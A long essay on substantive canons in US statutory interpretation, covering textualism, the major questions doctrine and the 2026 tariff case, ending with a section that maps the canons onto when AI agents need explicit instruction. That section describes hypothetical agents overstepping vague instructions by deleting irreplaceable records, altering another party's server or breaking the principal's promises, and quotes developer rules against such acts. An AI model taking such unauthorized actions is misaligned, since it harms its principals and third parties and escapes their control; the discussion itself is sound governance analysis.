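Eidelson and Stephenson start from textualists' stated view that Congress makes law only by enacting a text, and that judges must apply that law without improving it. A canon conflicts with this view only if its force comes from something other than what a reasonable reader would take the lawmaker to have said. For example, one old canon favors readings that comply with international law. A judge might follow it because Congress would have wanted to comply had it considered the matter, or because complying is good. Neither reason concerns what the statute communicates, so a textualist should not rely on either.

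One textualist reply is that some canons called substantive describe how people understand laws. If a shop's sign reads "Everything Is On Sale", customers know that it doesn't refer to the cash register or to goods in other shops. In the same way, readers may assume that a law about "any person" concerns people in the lawmaker's own country. Eidelson and Stephenson accept that this could justify a basic presumption against extraterritoriality. They are less sure about more elaborate versions, in which a judge works out which foreign cases Congress would have wanted to cover.

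Scalia made a similar argument about state immunity. He thought that taking it away is so unusual that one would expect Congress to do it expressly, so the clear-statement rule is perhaps only an "exaggerated" form of ordinary reading. But the exaggeration is a problem, because while an ordinary reader might well hesitate to conclude that a vague law exposed states to damages, few would have hesitated over "any recipient of Federal assistance" in *Atascadero*.

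Barrett, by then a justice, defended the major questions doctrine in the same way in her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), where the Court rejected a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt. She reasoned that a grocer who tells a clerk to buy apples has not authorized him to buy an unlimited number, and that readers should likewise be slow to conclude that Congress has given an agency enormous power in passing.

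Eidelson and Stephenson doubt that Congress rarely gives agencies large powers, particularly in laws about complicated and changing problems. They also argue that even if Barrett were right about Congress's habits, her assumption would affect a statute's meaning only if lawmakers could count on their readers to share it. Many well-informed people might believe that Congress tends to favor business, but that belief does not help anyone interpret a particular statute. People disagree at least as much about how Congress treats agencies.

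Another defense is that a canon becomes part of the language of statutes once courts have used it long enough. Scalia imagined the Supreme Court announcing that it would read "is" as "is not", and then always doing so. Congress would learn to draft accordingly, and courts could sensibly read its later laws that way. This defense works only for laws that Congress wrote after the canon was established, so it could not justify *Dellmuth*. It also requires drafters to pay attention to the canon. If courts learn that drafters ignore it, they should stop using it to interpret what those drafters write. And the defense gives the Court no reason to keep the canon for future laws, since Congress could adapt to its absence just as well.

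In 2010, Barrett gave a third answer, that the Constitution authorizes some canons. Eidelson and Stephenson point out that a constitutional value is still something the judge adds to the statute, because its weight doesn't depend on what Congress communicated. There would be no conflict with textualism if the Constitution required Congress to speak clearly on a subject, but it is hard to find a clause that does so for wetlands. Judges who rely instead on the general idea of federalism face Manning's objection.

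Finally, several justices have suggested that textualists may use canons when the text is ambiguous. The difficulty is that textualists seldom admit to being stuck. In *Limtiaco v. Camacho* (2007), the Court interpreted a law that limited Guam's debt to 10% of the "aggregate tax valuation" of its property. This could mean the property's market value or the lower value that Guam assigned for tax purposes. The dissenters thought the words alone left a coin toss, and argued that the lower figure served the law's purpose poorly because Guam could change it. The Court's textualists chose the lower figure anyway, as the more natural reading. (Guam then raised its assessment rate and cut its tax rate to match, which lifted the debt limit.)

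Scalia was just as confident about the classroom example of a rule against vehicles in a park. He concluded that it bans mopeds and ambulances but allows bicycles and toy cars, and thought only the Segway was a close call. A textualist who can settle these questions without a canon will rarely need one to break a tie. Some statutes leave the answer open, such as a patent law about supplying "a substantial portion" of an invention's parts, and a judge has to rely on something besides the text to apply them. But courts also apply clear-statement rules to statutes without such open-ended language.

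Eidelson and Stephenson conclude that textualists should either give up most substantive canons or admit that their method is not what they have claimed. This argument is very strong against the stricter rules, such as the 1980s rule on state immunity, but weaker against the presumptions about foreign conduct and past events, because ordinary readers may well share them.

### Replies from readers, values and unwritten law

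Brian Slocum and Kevin Tobia, law professors who study how ordinary people understand legal rules, argue that the line between semantic and substantive canons is too sharp. A presumption can protect a value and also reflect how people read. If most people assume that a new penalty applies only to future conduct, a textualist can rely on that assumption even if the presumption also protects a value. The dispute is therefore partly about evidence, and the evidence will not support every canon. For example, the surveys that tested Doerfler's account of clarity do not support a canon that depends on high stakes.

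MacPhee (2026), in *The Textualist Basis for Substantive Canons*, argues that the law is the text itself and not an intention behind it, so nobody can object that a canon departs from what Congress intended. In his view, a law's meaning depends on how a reasonable person understands its words, and reasonable people rely on more than the words themselves. They take a criminal statute modeled on an old common-law crime to require a guilty state of mind, even if the statute does not mention one. If a law ordered "the winning party" to pay the other side's legal fees, they would see a misprint and read "losing". MacPhee thinks that reasonable people also read laws in light of certain values, and he defends lenity and the federalism canon on that basis.

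He is right that textualists already rely on much that is not in the text. But Eidelson and Stephenson also ask what a reasonable reader would understand, not what legislators privately intended, so the disagreement is about what that reader knows and values. Almost everyone would notice the misprint about legal fees, but far fewer would open the Clean Water Act assuming that land use is for the states to regulate. A judge who attributes that assumption to the reasonable reader may only be describing someone who shares the judge's views.

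*The Law of Interpretation* (Baude and Sachs 2017) had already offered an approach that does not depend on a reasonable reader. Baude and Sachs discuss a contract to ship cotton on a vessel called the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name and sailed months apart, and each party had a different one in mind. No amount of study would reveal which ship the contract meant. Modern American contract law settles such cases by fault, favoring one party's meaning if the other had reason to know of it. They argue that unwritten legal rules likewise help determine what law a statute creates, and that some canons are among those rules. They would judge a linguistic canon by whether it describes usage accurately, and a legal canon by whether it is part of American law.

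This is probably the best defense of the older canons. A judge who applies a long-settled presumption against retroactive laws is following law, even if the presumption is not evidence of what English words mean. It is harder to defend a rule that the Court has recently invented or made much stricter, unless judges also have the authority to change the rules of interpretation. To use this defense, textualists would have to stop insisting that the enacted words are the whole of the law, which is close to one of the two choices Eidelson and Stephenson gave them.

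### The tariff case

The Supreme Court justices argued at length about these questions in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. In 2025, President Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with some exemptions. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and a dozen states sued, and six justices held that the act does not authorize any tariffs.

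Much of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion is ordinary interpretation. Tariffs are taxes, and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and usually adds limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% and a maximum duration of 150 days. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

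Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this was enough. She counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in the key provision, which together give the president 99 powers. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so a power to tax imports would be "the odd man out". She read the words in context, applied some common sense about how Congress delegates, and saw no need for a clear-statement rule.

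Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, showed that the ordinary reading was less one-sided than she suggested. Everyone accepted that the president could use the act to block all imports from China. Kavanaugh found it strange that the president could do that but not charge a tariff of one dollar. President Richard Nixon's lawyers had also relied on the same words in an earlier statute to defend a 10% tariff, and an appeals court had agreed two years before Congress passed the 1977 act.

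Roberts also made an argument that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He wrote that under the major questions doctrine, the president needed clear authorization from Congress for such an extraordinary power and did not have it. Gorsuch and Barrett wrote separately and disagreed about what kind of rule the doctrine is.

Gorsuch regards it as a clear-statement rule that protects Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to legislate. He openly calls it a "dice-loading" rule and argues that courts have long applied similar rules to people who exercise someone else's authority. In 1786, an English court held that a company of knife-makers could not seize badly made forks because Parliament had not expressly given it that power. In 1841, another held that the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owners' credit, even in an emergency. Gorsuch sees Congress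 as the principal, the party whose instructions count, and executive officials as its agents.

He thinks the rule matters more for Congress than for a mine owner, who can withdraw the manager's authority. If a court wrongly finds that Congress has given the president a power, the president can veto any bill to take it back. This argument resembles Elhauge's for choosing the reading that Congress can more easily correct. It is a good practical reason for caution, but not a claim about what the 1977 act means.

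Barrett objected to it for that reason. She asked how a judge protects the Constitution by blocking Congress from giving the president a power that the Constitution allows it to give. She accepts the major questions doctrine only as part of reading text in context, which includes legal conventions and the fact that Article I makes Congress the lawmaker. The old cases Gorsuch cited might show what an informed reader would expect, but she did not think they established a rule that lets courts reject the most natural reading. She would not abandon the strong canons that courts already use, but she is skeptical of adding new ones.

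Her position leaves those existing canons without a textualist defense. Precedent may be a good reason to keep the rule on state immunity, but her question about judges obstructing Congress also applies to that rule wherever Congress has the power to remove the immunity.

Gorsuch replied persuasively that common sense does not explain all the earlier major questions cases. In 2000, the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco products, although Congress had defined drugs to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". As he noted, common sense suggests that nicotine fits that definition. Barrett answered that she had never claimed common sense alone could explain all the cases. But if constitutional structure supplies the rest of the explanation, her version of the doctrine is difficult to distinguish from his. The law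 professor Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, concludes that her support for the doctrine is now "nominal at best".

### The babysitter and the credit card

Barrett's best-known example, from her *Nebraska* concurrence, is a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thinks most people would say the babysitter went beyond her instructions, although the trip was fun. They can reach that answer without a canon if they understand what parents and babysitters normally expect.

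Gorsuch replied that the babysitter example depends on a norm about delegation. The babysitter is acting for the parents, so she needs clear permission to do anything extraordinary. If one parent had said the same words to the other, the trip might have been fine, as Barrett agrees. Gorsuch added that the answer would be less obvious on a kibbutz, where the community raises children together.

He is right that a norm is involved, but the norm is not external to the instruction. The parent and the babysitter both know it, and each knows that the other does, so the parent can rely on it without mentioning it. The kibbutz example supports Barrett's view. The same words would convey something different there because the speaker and the listener would share different expectations.

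The example is less helpful when Barrett applies it to Congress, because legislators, officials and the public disagree about how much a president may do under a broad emergency law. Some would compare the president to the babysitter, and others to someone the parents hired specifically to deal with emergencies while they were out of reach. There is even some doubt about the original story, because when Tobia, Walters and Slocum asked ordinary people about it, most did not think that the babysitter had broken the parent's rule.

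The example still shows where Barrett and Gorsuch would reach different results. In *Nebraska*, Barrett wrote that other clues could justify the trip, such as tickets to the park on the kitchen counter or similar trips in the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 20% confident from the instruction alone that the parent allowed the trip, and 65% confident after learning about past trips. Barrett would presumably then accept the trip as the more natural reading. A judge whose clear-statement rule required 85% confidence, like the rule for the invented laboratory law, would still rule against the babysitter. Both judges would allow the trip if the parent had said "you can take them away overnight".

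Kagan would treat the babysitter example much as Barrett does, since she also considers context and common sense. They differ mainly in their common-sense assumptions about Congress. Kagan thinks Congress often delegates broadly on purpose, so she might expect a general instruction to cover more.

### Counting the votes

The six justices who voted against the tariffs did not all accept the same theory. The table lists the main propositions and the justices who accepted each one in the Supreme Court opinions they wrote or joined.

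| Proposition | Justices | Votes |
|---|---|---:|
| The 1977 act does not authorize tariffs | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | 6 |
| The way Congress delegates tariff power elsewhere helps show what the act means | The same six | 6 |
| Outside foreign affairs, executive actions of major significance need clear authorization from Congress | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | 6 |
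| These tariffs needed clear authorization and lacked it | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | 3 |
| The major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | 3 |
| The doctrine is valid and can defeat a reading that would ordinarily win | Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | 4 |
| The doctrine is valid but only helps find the most natural reading | Barrett | 1 |

Roberts is missing from the last two rows because his opinion supports both. He quoted Barrett's *Nebraska* concurrence several times on what a reasonable interpreter would expect, but he also relied on the separation of powers as a reason to demand clear authorization.

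Max Sarinsky, a lawyer whose institute filed a brief in the case, reaches a different count in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*. He argues that at least five justices, and plausibly eight, treat the doctrine as a linguistic canon that helps find the best reading. His five include Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson. But Kagan described the doctrine as a demand for something more explicit than would ordinarily be enough, and rejected it for that reason. All three favor ordinary interpretation, but that doesn't mean they endorse Barrett's account of the doctrine.

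Sarinsky reaches eight by adding the dissenters, who fit even less well. Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine matters only when the government's reading would otherwise succeed, and called it a "thumb on the scale". Seven justices therefore described the doctrine as something stronger than ordinary reading, though only four of them approve of it.

The doctrine may not have affected the result in *Learning Resources*. Kagan's group and Barrett all thought that the natural reading excluded tariffs, so there were four votes for that result without any special rule. Roberts would probably have been the fifth, since his textual arguments don't depend on the doctrine and, as Levin observes, nothing in his opinion suggests that he would have decided differently without it. Kavanaugh, however, was confident that a majority would have upheld the tariffs in an ordinary case, and he pointed out that only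 Kagan's group claimed that the words "regulate" and "importation" by themselves exclude tariffs.

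## How consistently courts apply the rules

Substantive canons may have made little difference in other cases besides *Learning Resources*. In *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* (2017), Krishnakumar examined 296 of the Court's statutory cases from Roberts's early years as chief justice and recorded which interpretive tools the justices relied on. She found that they seldom invoked substantive canons and that the canons rarely determined the outcome.

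Krishnakumar concluded that much of the longstanding criticism of these canons was wrong, or at least overstated, about the modern Court. Critics had complained that the canons defeat what Congress wanted, let judges draw different meanings from the same text, and make decisions unpredictable. The cases she studied predate *Sackett* and the recent major questions decisions, however, so the canons may matter more now.

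Mendelson's *Change, Creation, and Unpredictability in Statutory Interpretation* (2018) tracked more than 30 canons over the Roberts Court's first ten years and was more critical. Most opinions applied at least one canon. This is compatible with Krishnakumar's result because Mendelson also counted semantic canons, such as the rule against reading a statute so that some of its words are redundant. The justices declined to apply even the most popular canons 20–30% of the time or more when they discussed them, often for reasons that were hard to predict. They applied lenity only about half the time. Some traditional canons had almost disappeared, and the Court had created new ones "out of whole cloth".

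Mendelson challenged the argument that canons give Congress a stable background for writing laws. She also found mismatches between the canons the Court used and those congressional staff accepted. These mismatches weaken the argument that a statute's silence is good evidence of what Congress wanted.

### What the counts leave out

A canon may have worked as intended even when a court declines to apply it. In *Yeskey*, for example, the state lost because the disability law was clear enough to satisfy the *Gregory* rule. Mendelson's 20–30% is therefore not an error rate. The Supreme Court also hears mostly difficult cases, often ones that have divided the lower courts, so even a fairly predictable canon might succeed only half the time in that Court.

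Counting opinions that discuss a canon also misses cases that met the canon's trigger but where no justice mentioned it. Suppose 100 cases meet the trigger, and the justices discuss the canon in 40 and apply it in 30. A researcher who counts only the discussions will report that the Court applied the canon 75% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. To find the other 60 cases, the researcher would have to decide which cases met the trigger, which is hard for a rule like *Gregory*'s because the justices cannot define its trigger.

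Neither kind of count measures whether a canon ever changed a judge's mind. In 1950, the law professor Karl Llewellyn published a famous table that paired canons with their opposites. For example, he paired the presumption that statutes are not retroactive with a rule that courts may apply remedial statutes retroactively to "promote the ends of justice". Doerfler (2021), in *Late-Stage Textualism*, explains that Llewellyn accepted that judges have to make choices in hard cases but objected to their pretending that the canons determined those choices.

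Doerfler also cites an earlier study by Krishnakumar of recent cases where the justices used the same tools to support opposite readings. She found evidence that canons do not make the justices vote against their policy preferences. If so, canons may rarely be decisive because the justices follow them mainly when they already agree with the result, a less comforting explanation of her 2017 findings.

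### A presumption that went missing

The Court sometimes fails to apply a canon that the case seems to call for. In *Chisom*, the majority ignored the *Gregory* rule on the day the Court announced it. In 2016, the Court set aside a more established canon, the presumption against preemption. Under this presumption, federal law does not displace state law in fields that states traditionally regulate unless Congress clearly intended it to.

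In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine sued a cigarette company under state law for advertising its cigarettes as "light". A clause in a federal statute expressly displaced some state rules on cigarette advertising. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, wrote that when such a clause has more than one plausible reading, courts ordinarily choose the one that preserves state law, and the Court let the suit proceed. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that courts should not apply this presumption in favor of state law when Congress has written an express clause, because they need only read the clause.

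Eight years later, Thomas wrote the majority opinion in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust*. Puerto Rico had passed a law to let its public utilities restructure their debts, and creditors argued that the federal Bankruptcy Code expressly displaced it. Thomas agreed, and stated in a single sentence that the Court does not use the presumption when a statute contains an express preemption clause. He did not explain how this affected *Altria*. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether the presumption still protects state laws on subjects such as product safety.

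Thomas's position is reasonable, and he had defended it at length in his 2008 dissent. Puerto Rico might well have lost under either approach. But a state legislature that relied on *Altria* had no warning of the change, and a lawyer who read only *Franklin* would not learn that the Court had ever held otherwise.

### One canon at two strengths

In 1997, William Wooden burgled ten units at a Georgia storage facility in one night. Years later, police found him with a gun, which his criminal record barred him from having. Under federal law, that offense carries a minimum sentence of 15 years if the person has committed three violent felonies "on occasions different from one another". Prosecutors counted each unit as a separate occasion.

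All nine justices ruled for Wooden in *Wooden v. United States* (2022), and Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied on the ordinary meaning of "occasion". But Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh disagreed with each other about lenity. Gorsuch wanted courts to favor the defendant whenever a reasonable doubt about the statute's meaning remains after ordinary interpretation. Kavanaugh would use lenity only for a "grievous" ambiguity, one that remains after courts have used every other interpretive tool, and he expected that to happen rarely if ever.

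If a judge is 65% confident that a criminal statute has its harsher meaning, Gorsuch's version of lenity would probably help the defendant, since a 35% chance of being wrong is a reasonable doubt. Kavanaugh's version would not, because the judge can still tell which reading is better. Both justices can cite precedents, so a lower-court judge can choose either version and call it the traditional rule. This may partly explain why lenity succeeded only about half the time in Mendelson's study.

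### When a canon enters the case

The disagreement over lenity is part of a wider dispute about ambiguity. Gluck explains that for decades courts had to find a text ambiguous before they could use legislative history or many of the canons. The theory was that an ambiguous text could not answer the question alone, and some judges thought Congress had left the gap for courts to fill. Several justices have now dropped this requirement for the canons they favor.

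Kavanaugh has done the most to reorganize the canons. Before he joined the Court, he called the distinction between clear and ambiguous text "often incoherent." Oxford Political Review's *Language and the Law* (2024) quotes his proposal that judges look for the best reading and "stop using ambiguity as the trigger" for canons. Without that trigger, a court has to decide whether to apply each canon from the start or hardly at all. The table gives his answers, mostly as Gluck describes them, and what they would mean for a judge who is 65% confident in the reading that the canon disfavors.

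| Canon | When Kavanaugh would use it | Likely effect at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Severability | From the start, as a presumption that someone must rebut | The canon may prevail |
| Major questions doctrine, outside foreign affairs | Even against a reading that would otherwise win | The canon may prevail |
| Lenity | Only for "grievous" ambiguity | None |
| Pro-tribal and veterans' canons | Only at the end, to break a tie | None |

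In *Learning Resources*, Roberts repeatedly called the emergency-powers act ambiguous before applying the major questions doctrine, while Gorsuch applied the doctrine despite finding no ambiguity. Roberts's reliance on ambiguity is awkward given his opinion in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old rule that courts must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. One reason he gave was that ambiguity "has always evaded meaningful definition".

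If doubt about whether judges can recognize ambiguity is a good reason to abandon *Chevron*, it is also a reason to question any canon that depends on ambiguity. In *Overruling Chevron Without a Coherent Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, Gluck (2025) asks why the Court singled out *Chevron* when interpretation is full of similar fictions. She argues that the Court still has no theory of what justifies the canons or when they apply. Roberts could answer that *Chevron* took the final decision away from judges, while the canons leave it with them. That difference is real, but it doesn't affect whether judges can recognize ambiguity.

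Doerfler offers a political explanation for the change. Textualist judges used to say that when a statute was unclear, they should leave things as they were, for example by deferring to an agency. Conservatives supported that approach until about 2015, when they began to favor judges who would intervene. Such judges had to treat statutes as having one best reading, so they had less room to admit ambiguity. The timing fits his explanation, but Kavanaugh's objection is also sincere and hard to answer, because judges can set different cutoffs for ambiguity.

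A judge who starts with the canon still faces that problem, because the judge must then decide whether the text is clear enough to overcome the canon. Walker (2026), in *Vagueness' Three Faces*, sees doctrines of this kind as a remnant of the literalism that judges claim to have abandoned.

### Canons of uncertain origin

At oral argument in a case involving the pro-tribal canon, Justice Kagan asked a lawyer when substantive canons exist and when they don't. According to Gluck, she said, "They're all over the place," and then, "Like, what are we doing here?"

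Under the veterans' canon, courts are supposed to resolve doubts about veterans' benefits in the veteran's favor. In *Rudisill v. McDonough* (2024), James Rudisill, an Army veteran, wanted to use education benefits he had earned under two programs through separate periods of service. The Court ruled for him on the text and noted that the canon would have favored him if the text had been ambiguous.

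Kavanaugh agreed with the result but questioned the canon. He traced it to a 1943 decision about a law that protected soldiers from lawsuits while they served, and found that later decisions had extended it to benefits without much justification. He argued that Congress has to divide limited money among many groups, and that judges have no obvious authority to favor one of them. Gluck reports that Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito also thought the canon's basis was uncertain.

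Kavanaugh's carefully explained doubts about the veterans' canon also apply to the rule that protects the federal treasury from unclear waivers of immunity. That rule, too, favors one side in a dispute over public money, and people like Stanmore Cooper have lost under it even though their reading of the statute was at least as good as the government's. A justice who rejects the veterans' canon for this reason should explain why courts should keep the immunity rule.

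The justices who oppose the major questions doctrine have a similar problem. Weeks before the tariff decision, Kagan and Jackson joined Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion in *Bowe v. United States* (2026). Michael Bowe, a federal prisoner, wanted to challenge his conviction again after later Supreme Court decisions undermined it, but an appeals court refused permission. A statute bars the Supreme Court from reviewing such refusals, but it appears among rules written largely for state prisoners, and the statute for federal prisoners refers back to it. Sotomayor wanted a clearer indication before concluding that Congress had taken away the Court's power to review Bowe's case.

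Gorsuch, who had dissented in *Bowe*, cited it in the tariff case against critics of clear-statement rules. His point is fair against anyone who objects to all such rules. Kagan could reply that she objects to the particular rule in the tariff case, because it is new and she doubts its premise about how Congress delegates. She would then need a way to tell good clear-statement rules from bad ones, and the rule in *Bowe* is an odd one for judges to exempt from suspicion, because it protects the Court's own jurisdiction.

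### Principle or preference

Bruhl (2025) observes that some justices appear to be trying to reconfigure the set of substantive canons. They may have good reasons to give canons different weights. A canon that protects a constitutional right has a stronger justification for overriding ordinary meaning than one that grew out of sympathy for a deserving group. A canon that accurately describes what Congress usually wants should apply from the start, because it is evidence of what the statute means. Severability may be one such canon, since Congress would often rather keep most of a law than lose all of it.

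Lenity is the hardest case for this defense of Kavanaugh's ranking. It is older than the Constitution, and it protects people's right to fair warning before the government imprisons them. If a canon's weight depended on its age or constitutional basis, lenity would rank above the major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in a majority opinion in 2022, but Kavanaugh ranks lenity lower. He might argue that lenity is a poor guide to what Congress wants, but critics make the same objection to the major questions doctrine.

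A researcher could get better evidence by starting the count from the parties' briefs, which would reveal many of the canons that the justices were asked to apply but ignored. People who did not know the outcomes could then judge whether each case met the conditions for applying the canon and how clear the statutory text was. Suppose they found 40 comparable cases, and in half of them the canon favored a certain justice's policy preference. The table gives two invented voting records.

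| | Applied when the canon favors the preferred result | Applied when it favors the other result | Overall rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Justice A | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 75% |
| Justice B | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 75% |

A count like Mendelson's would make the two justices look equally inconsistent. Justice A's record could reflect differences among the statutes or ordinary disagreement about clarity, but Justice B's would be hard to explain without considering the results of the cases. A justice's policy preferences are difficult to measure, and many cases about bankruptcy or filing deadlines have no obvious political side. The comparison would also have to be limited to one canon, because a justice who sincerely values state autonomy will apply the federalism rules more often than the pro-tribal ones.

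The most informative votes are those that go against a justice's apparent preference. Scalia cast one in *Clark*, when he extended a limit on detention that he had opposed in *Zadvydas*. A justice can make such votes more likely by stating a canon's strength before it affects a result. Kavanaugh described his version of lenity in *Wooden*, a case the defendant won anyway, so readers can check whether he keeps to it when he would rather see the defendant go free.

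## Which actions by AI agents could call for explicit instruction

A company that builds AI agents can decide in advance how explicit an instruction must be. An AI agent is a system that acts for a principal, for example by editing files or sending money. The principal's instructions are often short. An ordinary reading of "Get the website ready for Monday" could include deleting an old customer database. The company could train the agent to act on that reading, or to wait for an instruction that mentions the database.

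For human agents, the law usually follows the ordinary reading of an instruction. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that human agents have implied authority to do what they "reasonably understand" the task to require. Suppose someone tells an assistant to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight so that it arrives by 10 a.m. The assistant may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the mail has been unreliable. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

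Human agents have a personal reason to check before acting, because they can be sued or even prosecuted for exceeding their authority. An AI agent has no such reason, which weakens the case for letting it rely on implied authority when a mistake would be serious. This difference matters much less for harmless choices such as picking a courier, where nobody would want an agent to need permission.

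### Seven candidates

The reasons behind the legal rules suggest when a developer might require more than a general instruction. The table pairs each rule with a comparable action by an agent.

| Legal rule | Comparable act | Reason that carries over | Words that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion on state government | Changing a system that someone else runs | The people who run it had no say in the instruction | "Change the firewall on the finance team's server" |
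| Sovereign immunity | Giving up the principal's legal or security protections | People rarely want this, and usually mention it when they do | "Turn off two-factor login for this account" |
| Conditions on federal money | Accepting binding terms | Nobody should owe something they did not know about | "Accept the one-year contract at $200 a month" |
| Treaty rights | Breaking the principal's promise to someone else | The other party relied on the promise and cannot object in time | "Cancel the caterer, even though we confirmed" |
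| Constitutional avoidance | Doing something that may be illegal | The principal may not want the risk, or may have no right to take it | An instruction that names the act and the legal doubt |
| Retroactivity | Undoing finished work | People relied on the work, and it may be impossible to restore | "Delete the 2024 interview recordings" |
| Extraterritoriality | Acting outside the assigned environment | People usually give instructions with that environment in mind | "Make the change on the live site too" |

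The pairings are this reference's own argument, but several of the acts also appear in published rules and research that did not start from the canons. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, treats spending money, deleting files, modifying outside documents and expanding access to systems as side effects that an agent should minimize. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists financial transfers, infrastructure changes and disclosures of information among the acts that need special control. The row on promises rests only on the comparison with treaties, and the idea that an agent should need express words before it gives up a legal claim rests only on the immunity cases.

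### One instruction, four acts

Suppose the founder of a small software company tells an agent to "clear out what we no longer need before launch". The agent has access to the company's files and accounts, and it finds four things it could remove:

- temporary files that the software can rebuild in minutes
- the only copy of some old interviews with customers
- a test server that belongs to a partner company, which shared its password
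- the free accounts of early testers, whom the founder promised access until the end of the year

The founder's words could cover all four. The decision rule suggested earlier for courts compares only applying an effect with withholding it, but an agent can usually also ask. The numbers in the table are invented, and interrupting the founder with a question counts as a loss of 1.

| Item | Chance the founder wants it gone | Harm if wrongly removed | Harm if wrongly kept | Expected harm from removing | Expected harm from keeping | Best choice |
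|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Temporary files | 98% | 2 | 5 | 0.04 | 4.9 | Remove |
| Interviews | 80% | 100 | 5 | 20 | 4 | Ask |
| Partner's server | 60% | 80 | 5 | 32 | 3 | Ask |
| Testers' accounts | 50% | 60 | 10 | 30 | 5 | Ask |

The agent should delete the temporary files without asking. It should ask before deleting the customer interviews, even though the founder probably wants them gone. Deleting them without asking would be the better choice only if the agent were more than 99% sure the founder wanted that. The instruction "Delete the old customer interviews" would make it sure enough. If the founder is on a plane until after the launch, the agent should keep the last three items and report that it kept them.

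A "yes" from the founder is enough authorization for the interviews but not for the partner's server. The founder has no right to remove the server, however clear the instruction, so the agent needs the partner's permission. Similarly, under the law of state immunity, Congress can write clearly and still lack the power to expose states to damages.

The testers' accounts raise the question of what evidence counts. Suppose the founder wrote last week, "We promised the testers December, but we can't afford it, so they'll have to go." Under the immunity rule in *Atascadero*, only the enacted text counted, so that message would not help. Under the treaty test in *Dion* it probably would, because it shows that the founder considered the promise and decided to break it. An agent has no good reason to ignore the message. If the founder had written only that the testers were expensive, the agent should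 still ask.

### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each rule a level of authority, and these levels resemble the ranking of canons by strength. A "guideline", such as a default tone, gives way to hints in the context, much as a rebuttable presumption gives way to legislative history. A user-level default gives way only to an explicit instruction, so it works like a clear-statement rule. Users cannot override a "root" rule.

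OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why some defaults need explicit words to change them. It says truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit instruction keeps any change visible. This reason differs from those in the table because it protects people's ability to predict what a model will do. Scalia defended a fixed presumption in *Morrison* on similar grounds.

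The 2025 Spec also contained a rule similar to a clear-statement canon. It prohibited high-risk activities, including hacking, deception, acquiring resources and creating sub-agents, "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". For ordinary work, it required the agent and the user to share an understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for approval. The agent had to stay within those limits even when exceeding them seemed to be in the user's interest.

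In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent is more cautious than a clear-statement rule would require. A user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. This request names the act and the emails, which would satisfy most courts. But in the approved response, the agent offers to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. This caution makes sense if the agent might misjudge which emails are promotional, since no wording of the instruction would remove that risk, but it would irritate a user who had already checked the folder.

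OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and put more weight on what people mean. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that models should understand what users want rather than follow instructions word for word. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

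OpenAI's revised Model Spec seems to relax the demand for explicit words in some respects but not others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, so a user can override it, but only explicitly. He was sorry to see the change, though it may make little practical difference, because the old rule already let users approve side effects. He also found a new instruction not to get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

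The revised Spec has a good answer to the worry that reading for intent gives an agent too much freedom. A model may predict that a user would regret sending an angry email and point this out, but it may not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The founder's agent was also only making a prediction when it was 80% sure about the interviews.

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes that document as emphasizing character and virtue, while OpenAI's consists of principles and rules of action, and he thinks the contrast has widened. Character may help with acts that nobody thought to list, but a list is easier to check because an outsider can see whether the agent had explicit permission without assessing its judgment.

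Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* in THE Journal, the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements determine what an agent should do once it knows it lacks permission, but not whether an instruction such as "clear out what we no longer need" gave permission.

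These companies mostly have to work out such rules for themselves. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

### Where the analogy breaks down

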